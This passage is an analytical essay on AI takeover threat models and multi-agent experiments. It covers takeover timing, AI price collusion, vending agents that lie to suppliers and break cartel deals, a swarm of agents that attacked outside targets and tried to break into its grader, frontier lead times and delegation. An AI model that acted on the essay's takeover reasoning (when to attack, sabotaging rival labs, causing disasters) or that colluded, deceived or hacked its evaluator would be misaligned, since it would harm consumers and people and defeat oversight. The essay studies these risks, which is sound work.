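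AIs might be able to bind themselves to agreements in ways that governments cannot. The reader who doubted the 10% example suggested that AIs could make agreements they were unable to break, then pursue a mix of their goals weighted by how powerful each was. For example, an AI that wanted red paperclips and one that wanted blue ones could agree to make 70% red and 30% blue. Several surviving AIs would then act together as one. In Veld's scenario, the American and Chinese AIs prevent betrayal through something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together throughout the Chinese company.

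The model doesn't cover how much people could do for themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AIs and humans would be more like a conventional war, and lag and takeoff times have no obvious meaning for the human side. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2026) discusses that conflict separately. Carlsmith expects a world with advanced AI to be better at detecting and restraining dangerous systems, partly with the help of AI tools that have no plans of their own.

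### Rivals that keep arriving

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model has a fixed number of AIs. Another argument accounts for developers continually releasing new ones, and compares a slow takeover to a battle royale, in which everyone fights until one is left. It assumes that the AIs have incompatible goals and will not compromise. An AI that needs years to prepare a takeover is then in danger from every new AI, including its own next version if the developers have changed its goals.

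Such an AI has to decide how long to wait. While it waits, it gathers money, knowledge and equipment that improve its chance of defeating humanity, but the number of AIs it would have to fight afterwards also grows. If every AI, including this one, were equally likely to win that fight, its overall chance of winning would be its chance of defeating humanity divided by the total number of AIs. The table shows two invented cases, both starting with one AI that has a 1% chance of defeating humanity.

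| Years waited | Chance doubles each year, number of AIs grows by half | Chance grows by half each year, number of AIs doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.08% |

The AI that gains power quickly should wait until it is almost certain to defeat humanity, then act before more rivals appear. The one that gains power slowly should attack at once because its position only gets worse, even though it will almost certainly fail. If most early AIs gained power slowly, people would see a series of failed attacks long before a successful one and could act on the warning.

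An AI could also try to delay the arrival of rivals by sabotaging other laboratories, or by arranging for a competitor to cause a disaster just bad enough to make people restrict new AI. Rivals might also ally with people against whichever AI was closest to winning. Each of these actions would make a slow takeover hard to miss.

This pressure can exist without misaligned goals. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that obey their owners. If takeoff is fairly slow and nobody stops others from building such AIs, they spread to many owners, and whoever attacks first probably wins.

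The two arguments disagree about the effect of adding rivals mainly because they assume different things about defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a defence is permanent once completed, so an AI surrounded by rivals can protect itself and then pursue other goals. In the battle royale, nothing protects an AI against stronger ones that arrive later. Real defences probably fall between the two, since software needs new repairs as attackers improve. An AI that could keep up with those repairs might wait, while one that was falling behind would have a reason to attack before its defences failed.

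In the battle royale argument too, slow change brings more agents, but that does not mean many would survive. The argument also makes long secret preparation by one AI less plausible, because the AI would have to stop people from building newer ones without being noticed.

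## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Researchers can test parts of the drift scenarios by putting several AI agents in one environment and watching how they interact. Many of these experiments concern prices, because economists can calculate the prices that competition and monopoly would each produce and compare the agents' prices with both. High prices also resemble drift in that they can arise without anyone asking for them.

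*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three classes. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fight or waste resources when they could have cooperated. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when competitors fix prices. The paper also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that its members lack) and multi-agent security. Critch's production web depends mostly on selection pressures, and Christiano's cascade of failures depends mostly on destabilising dynamics. The experiments below are mainly about collusion.

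### Pricing agents

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 agents ran two competing firms for 300 rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, could not send messages, and was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. Fish and colleagues compared the results with the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and with the price that a monopolist owning both firms would choose. They ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts, and one prompt brought profits close to monopoly levels. The other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price can increase sales, led to lower prices.

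All the agents in that main experiment used the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four firms in a similar market and ran them with cheap models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each of the eleven line-ups had 20 runs of 200 rounds. A unit cost 1.00 to make, the Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Firms had a strong incentive to undercut each other. If three charged the monopoly price and the fourth charged 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rose from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and each rival's fell to 0.08.

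Lee measured collusion by the index

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

so that 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. These are eight of the eleven line-ups:

| Firms in the market | Δ | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
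| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms scored negative because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed. Prices were also too high in four of the all-Gemini runs, where they stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini firm opened. Each firm in those runs made less than half of what it would have made under competition, but the agents described the arrangement as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

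These results are some evidence against the idea that a group-level process continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. The costs, customers and instructions were the same in every line-up, but the outcome ranged from almost complete collusion to none, depending on which models ran the firms. However, Critch's argument relies on competition replacing one kind of agent with another, which couldn't happen in Lee's market because no firm could go bankrupt, grow or switch to a rival's software. A version in which unprofitable firms had to adopt the most profitable firm's model would be a better test.

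The mixed markets did produce what was in effect a cartel, though no agent had instructions to form one. Gemini opened with the highest price and was the first to stop cutting its price as prices fell, which kept prices up across the market. This mainly benefited its rivals, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales at Gemini's expense. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, and this order held in every pairing.

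It is less clear whether mixing models weakens collusion. Across all line-ups, Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the market with one of each model, Δ was well below the single-model average, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents did weaken collusion. Its agents differed in ways that included patience and model size, while Lee varied the developer, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

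### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

Prices can be high because firms have formed a cartel and punish anyone who undercuts, or because each agent has a habit of charging too much, whatever the others charge. To tell these apart, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, usually by 10%. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63, a rival that enforces the cartel should cut its price too in the next round, while a rival with a fixed habit will stay at 1.81, as it does in the original market.

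Of the nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models mentioned them too but never retaliated. In Lee's markets, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude firms answered a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five.

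Fish and colleagues had observed that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to care only about the current round, which had no reason to punish anyone, and this weakens that part of the early result. Fish and colleagues also had more direct evidence. When they reset finished runs to an earlier point and inserted worries about a price war into an agent's notes, prices were higher. So the agents may have feared a punishment that their rivals would not have carried out.

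Tran and Yu then trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to higher profit. What it learned depended on its training partner:

| Training partner | What the model learned | What two copies did together |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup | Charged about the Nash price |
| A rival that copied its last price | Never to undercut | Made about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but neither answered a price cut |
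| A rival that often cheated | To match the rival's cuts | Made about 1.5 times the Nash profit, and each followed a price cut in full |

The last row describes a successful training run. Tran and Yu had trained the model only to do well against a cheat, but when two copies met, each one's habit of matching price cuts made a 10% cut unprofitable for the other. This produced a self-enforcing cartel, although neither copy had learned to run one. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly, and small price cuts were still profitable. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished it from the pair that never retaliated.

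Some evidence of a group effect also comes from real markets, though not from language models. Lee cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Changing the agents or changing the market

Critch suggested that changing the structure of a market might be easier than changing its participants one at a time. Garra's experiment allows a small test of this. Garra first repeated the study by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4 and got weaker collusion. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, 29% ended above the Nash price.

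Garra then tried three remedies. Warning the agents in their prompts had the smallest effect, reducing the overcharging but not ending it. Making firms pay expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller that priced at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level predicted for a market with such a seller.

Other researchers got different results from warnings. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to cost and below the Nash price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. A regulator could not assume that a warning that worked on one model would work on another. All of these remedies also require a regulator that can still impose them,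 and the governments in Critch's story no longer could.

### AI shopkeepers

Agents have a more varied job in *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. It starts with $500 in the version its developers tested this year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

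The most recent results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each model ran alone six times, and then the three competed in four games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

None of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three lied to suppliers, but they also did so when running alone, so competition with other AIs cannot fully explain the lying.

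Earlier models behaved very differently. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote to one another under pseudonyms. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the price the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the managers that Opus 5 had broken the agreement.

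Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Nobody had told these agents to form cartels, but the cartels were not purely a product of the group, because individual models explicitly suggested them. Some models were much more likely to do so than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to start price collusion. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which is closer to one agent trying to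 dominate than to a gradual loss of control to many.

Ngo and others doubted that AI systems with different interests would stay united against people, and these agents often broke their agreements for a small gain. However, they could not inspect each other's code or make binding promises, and the only punishment they faced was price cutting. Accounts of AI alliances usually assume that more advanced systems would solve these problems.

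In Microsoft's open-source simulation *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some agents shop for people and others sell for businesses, and the two sides search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. It compares the agents with ideal behaviour and with markets that have no agents, and tests how easily sellers can manipulate the shopping agents. This kind of experiment could show that customers do worse even though each has an agent working for them, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concerns than a cartel between two firms.

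### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Whether many AI systems behave like one depends partly on how similar they are. Copies of the same model can behave almost identically. In Lee's experiment, every Claude firm opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini firm at exactly 3.00, in 220 cases each. The firms had not communicated and had no history to react to yet. If thousands of businesses used one of these models, they might all make the same opening move on the same day.

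Models from different developers also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of asking several models. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

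*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps. Even a thousand would be worth only about 1.3.

This probably overstates how alike the models are. Suppose the available evidence supports a 20% chance of an event, and two good forecasters both say so. If the event happens, both forecasts are off by 80 percentage points, although neither forecaster made a mistake. Forecasters who use the evidence well will therefore have correlated errors even if they share no flaw. The human figures also come from other research, so they may not be a fair comparison.

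*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoided some of this problem by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they picked the same wrong answer. With four options and random mistakes, they would agree a third of the time. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or shared a basic design, and also if both were highly accurate. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the agreement. Still, the result suggests that developers' models are becoming more alike in their mistakes as they improve.

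Shared errors make it easier for many systems to fail at once, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure, and harder for one company's model to catch another's mistakes. But shared errors do not make the systems one agent. Lee's four models behaved quite differently in the same market. In two of Tran and Yu's nine training runs against the cheat, even copies of the same model undercut each other until they were selling at or below cost. Those copies were two agents by the test of whether systems might seriously come into conflict, since each had its own profits to protect.

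Lee cites work by Papachristou and Yuan, who found that language models forming networks prefer to connect with models like themselves. If this preference also applied to sharing money or information, copies of a model working for different owners might favor one another more than their owners expected.

### Could general ability come from many narrower agents?

Most safety research assumes that the AI to be controlled is a single powerful system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. One might be good at finding data, another at writing software and a third at negotiating contracts. They could form something like a company, or trade in a market where each agent learns from prices what the others need. Together they could do things that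 no member could do alone, much as a company can build an aeroplane although no employee knows how to make every part. The paper argues that narrow specialists may also cost less for some work than a system that can do everything.

If the hypothesis is right, connecting existing agents might produce a dangerous level of ability even if no laboratory trains a more powerful model. Tests of each model before release would not reveal it. This change in capability would involve many agents but could still happen quickly, since a better way for agents to find and pay one another might spread in weeks.

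According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer recently asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen. Because one general model directed the work, the team was more like a single organisation than a group of independent specialists. The demonstration also had no control in which one agent was given the same total computing power, so it doesn't show whether the number of agents mattered.

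The same model also did well in tests of programming, office work and controlling a two-armed robot. This is some evidence against the idea that general ability will come first from narrow agents, because single models can already do a wide range of work. Groups may still extend what those models can do.

### What nobody has tested yet

In the pricing experiments, the customers are a formula, so they cannot complain, vote, form a union or start their own shop. The Arena has managers the agents can appeal to, but in the July contest the managers accepted complaints and never intervened. These experiments can therefore show that agents produce results people would not want, but not whether people could stop them.

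The experiments are also short. Two or three hundred pricing rounds, or a simulated year of selling drinks, leave little time for the gradual growth in dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The stakes are artificial too, and the models in the July contest identified the setting as a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought the results still had meaning, because nobody has shown that current models behave as differently in games and real life as people do. But the company accepted that the runs were closer to anecdotes than a reliable comparison of models.

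A more direct test would put people in charge of a simulated economy and let them hand over as much of it as they liked to AI agents. Suppose the players ask for 10% more food production every fifty rounds, and at first they get it. If production rises by only 2% after the agents have begun trading mostly with one another, the players have lost influence, even if they are richer than before. They could then try to replace the agents or run the farms themselves. Running the same economy with one AI in charge of every firm would show whether the number of agents matters. Such a test could measure how hard it is for the players to recover control inside the game, but the researchers could always switch the game off.

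## What the AI industry shows about leads and delegation

One AI system could seize control more easily if its developer were far ahead of the rest. Gradual loss of control to many systems requires many capable systems and people who keep delegating more to them. By December 2026 there was some evidence on both conditions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

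### How far ahead the leaders are

The best independent measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. They show how long an ability takes to spread beyond the companies that first had it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model's score and the first open model to match it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in hacking skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a British government institute's estimate for the same skills.

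| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete half the time | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Test scores on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best model, 177 for Amazon's |
| British institute, in Semafor | Hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
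| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate how far the open models lag. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, put them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below. A small firm that wants to match the leaders still has to rent the same kind of hardware.

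Some big companies are further behind than the open models. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, though Meta also has a stronger version. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on equipment and buildings that year, so money alone does not put a company at the frontier.

All these comparisons use released models, and the leaders have better ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match had also been held back for four months, Kimi would be about seven months behind that developer. The gaps between the leaders need not be any larger than these comparisons show, since each leader has unreleased models.

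### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had built many other results. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solving 3-SAT means setting each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways.

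OpenAI released its refutation with a computer-checkable proof on 26 October, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's method on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have copied the published proof.

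The two companies evidently had unreleased models that were similarly good at this kind of work. If one had been years ahead, the other would probably not have solved such a famous problem in the same month.

The dates are still consistent with a gap of several months. Suppose one company's model could have solved the problem in July and the other's only in October, but neither company tried until October. The results would then appear days apart despite a three-month lead. Two correct proofs also do not show whether one model needed a hundred times as much computing power as the other. And people pay far more attention when two companies solve a famous problem at about the same time than to the many smaller problems that only one of them has solved.

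Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By then, no one had a lead in knowing the result, much as Hanson would have expected. But reading the proof did not give anyone access to the model that found it, or to the next discovery it might make.

### Is AI research widening the gap?

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Outside evidence supports him. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the speedup to AI's help, WPXI reports.

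So far, the open models have not fallen further behind in calendar time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a four-month lag in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three months, although the two methods differ. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the leading models improved twice as fast and the open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be sixteen points.

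In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the ability to choose good experiments and interpret their results, a skill that could make such a gap matter. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. The models could only propose experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for every participant on a single chip, with 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the benchmark.

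The main score is the computing time the best human needs divided by the computing time a model needs to get an equally good result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' score doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then.

This changes what a given delay costs a rival. If the trend applied to the companies' own research, a follower's AI would get this share of the leader's progress from the same computing time:

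| Follower's delay | Doubling every 14 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 50% |
| 6 months | 74% | 25% |
| 12 months | 55% | 6% |

A company six months behind the leader would once have needed about a third more computing power to make up for its weaker AI. At the recent pace of progress, it would need four times as much.

The table probably exaggerates. The problems had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models' advantage fell by about half in a version that hid the scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no acceleration in the quality of the final results. By that measure, the best models doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, so a follower six months behind would get about three-quarters as far as the leader. Recent models have improved mostly by reaching good solutions sooner. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified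 contained a really new idea, but neither did any of the human ones.

The skill could still affect how fast a takeoff is. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and it raised from 51% to 88% the chance that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate. In an economic model by other researchers, progress becomes self-sustaining under most assumptions if AI directs all the research. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, this happens only under more favourable assumptions. How much the companies delegate could therefore help determine whether a leader pulls away.

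Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that open models are gaining on closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I don't expect that, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Mozilla's own technology chief also described the report as partly advocacy.

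The cost of hardware limits how many companies can compete. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), in Fortune, lists spending plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total about $740 billion for 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. In Sytsma's model, the leader extends its lead by spending its profits on more hardware, but so far much of the money has come from investors. The Next Web reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. As long as investors back several companies, the high cost leaves a small group of rivals rather than a single company.

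### What people already hand over

AI companies have delegated most of their programming to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Scientific American gives an earlier figure of 80%, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding tool in early 2025.

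A company can let AI write its code and still decide what to build, but it is tempting to delegate those decisions too. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run with a human expert cost $9,123, and the model also chose better experiments. A laboratory that kept people in charge of choosing experiments would pay about thirty times as much for slower progress, which is the kind of pressure Critch describes.

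Governments also face pressure to delegate to AI, though it is milder. The US National Hurricane Center uses a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, but people still issue the official forecast. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that by early September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. Forecasters who overrule the model may therefore make the forecast worse, which gives them a good reason to overrule it less often. The storm's actual path soon shows which forecast was right, whereas Christiano is concerned with decisions that get no such check.

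The largest study of delegation in private life is *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, the last two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude so that people didn't have to read them. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of giving the user false beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 of giving them moral judgements that were not really their own, and about 1 in 6,000 of leading them to act against their values.

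Rates were higher when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Some users had Claude write entire messages to a partner or relative and apparently sent them unchanged. Such conversations became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations. If developers train models on those ratings, they may encourage the behaviour without meaning to.

The study measured only the potential for harm, because a conversation does not show what the user later believed or did. It also covered only one company's chatbot. Even a small rate matters, though, when so many people use chatbots. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would be about 770,000 conversations a day.

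AI agents have also gone beyond what people delegated to them. This summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, which Amodei describes as a "fanatically devoted collective". If agents count as separate when they might come into conflict with each other, the swarm was closer to one agent than to many, so the incident resembles the early part of a seizure of control more than a gradual loss of it.

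Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. That is longer than most estimates of the gap between developers, so if he is right about the timing, several companies could have agents capable of this within a few months of one another.

### The November dispute

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about how far delegation should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once it is safe to do so. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars have fewer accidents than people, it is hard to justify letting people drive. Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

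Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, but that only some think it would be good.

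Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post, in which he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" without building anything different. Axios stood by its report.

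All three executives publicly reject government by AI while selling systems that do more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction is sensible for a single task, but in the drift scenarios nobody ever hands over government. The mayor in the policing example stays in office while the city delegates one task after another. An executive could therefore sincerely oppose government by AI and still contribute to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

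### Voters and data centres

Many Americans are opposing data centres rather than passively accepting them, which supports Jedlička's criticism of the drift scenarios. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that year, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices.

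The opponents mostly cite bills, water and air pollution. A company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power station, which would give nobody more control over AI. It could also build in another county or country. But the votes show that people can organise against AI while they still control something it needs. The votes may also affect leads, since a company that has already built its data centres would suffer less from new restrictions than a rival that still needs permission.

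### What a compulsory wait would do to a lead

AI companies have started asking for limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to restrain everyone. Critch's company directors are in the same position. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support.

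Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If American companies are about three months apart, a six-week delay is about half of one company's lead over the next.

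But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody else saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Independent evaluators inside the company could help, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

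Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes a law. He opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Part of his proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), some critics consider this far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI.

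The effect of a wait on the leader would depend on who has to observe it:

| Who has to wait | Effect on the leader's lead in time |
|---|---|
| Every developer, after each major new model | None, because each loses the same time |
| Only a developer whose model is the most capable yet | It shrinks by up to the full wait with each new model |
| Only developers in some countries | Leads within those countries stay the same, but leads over everyone else shrink |

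The second rule could remove a three-month lead in a single round. A follower that matched the leader's model could use its own immediately, while the leader was still waiting or had just started. This would make one dominant developer less likely but leave more companies at the frontier, each with a strong reason to hurry.

Under the third rule, an American lead of 6 to 12 months over China would cover two to four 90-day waits if the leader made no progress while waiting. The lead would last longer than that, because the leader's staff could continue with the previous model. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the leader back by only 45 days, and the lead would cover twice as many waits. Chinese developers that learn from American models would also have less to copy, as in Gan's model.

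A wait that every developer observed would not change anyone's lead in time, but it could make a runaway leader less likely. Larsen expects one AI to pull ahead if each generation builds the next more quickly. A 90-day wait per generation would allow only about four generations a year, however good the AI became at research. The limit would be less effective if a single generation could bring an enormous improvement, or if a developer called its new model a minor update to avoid the wait.
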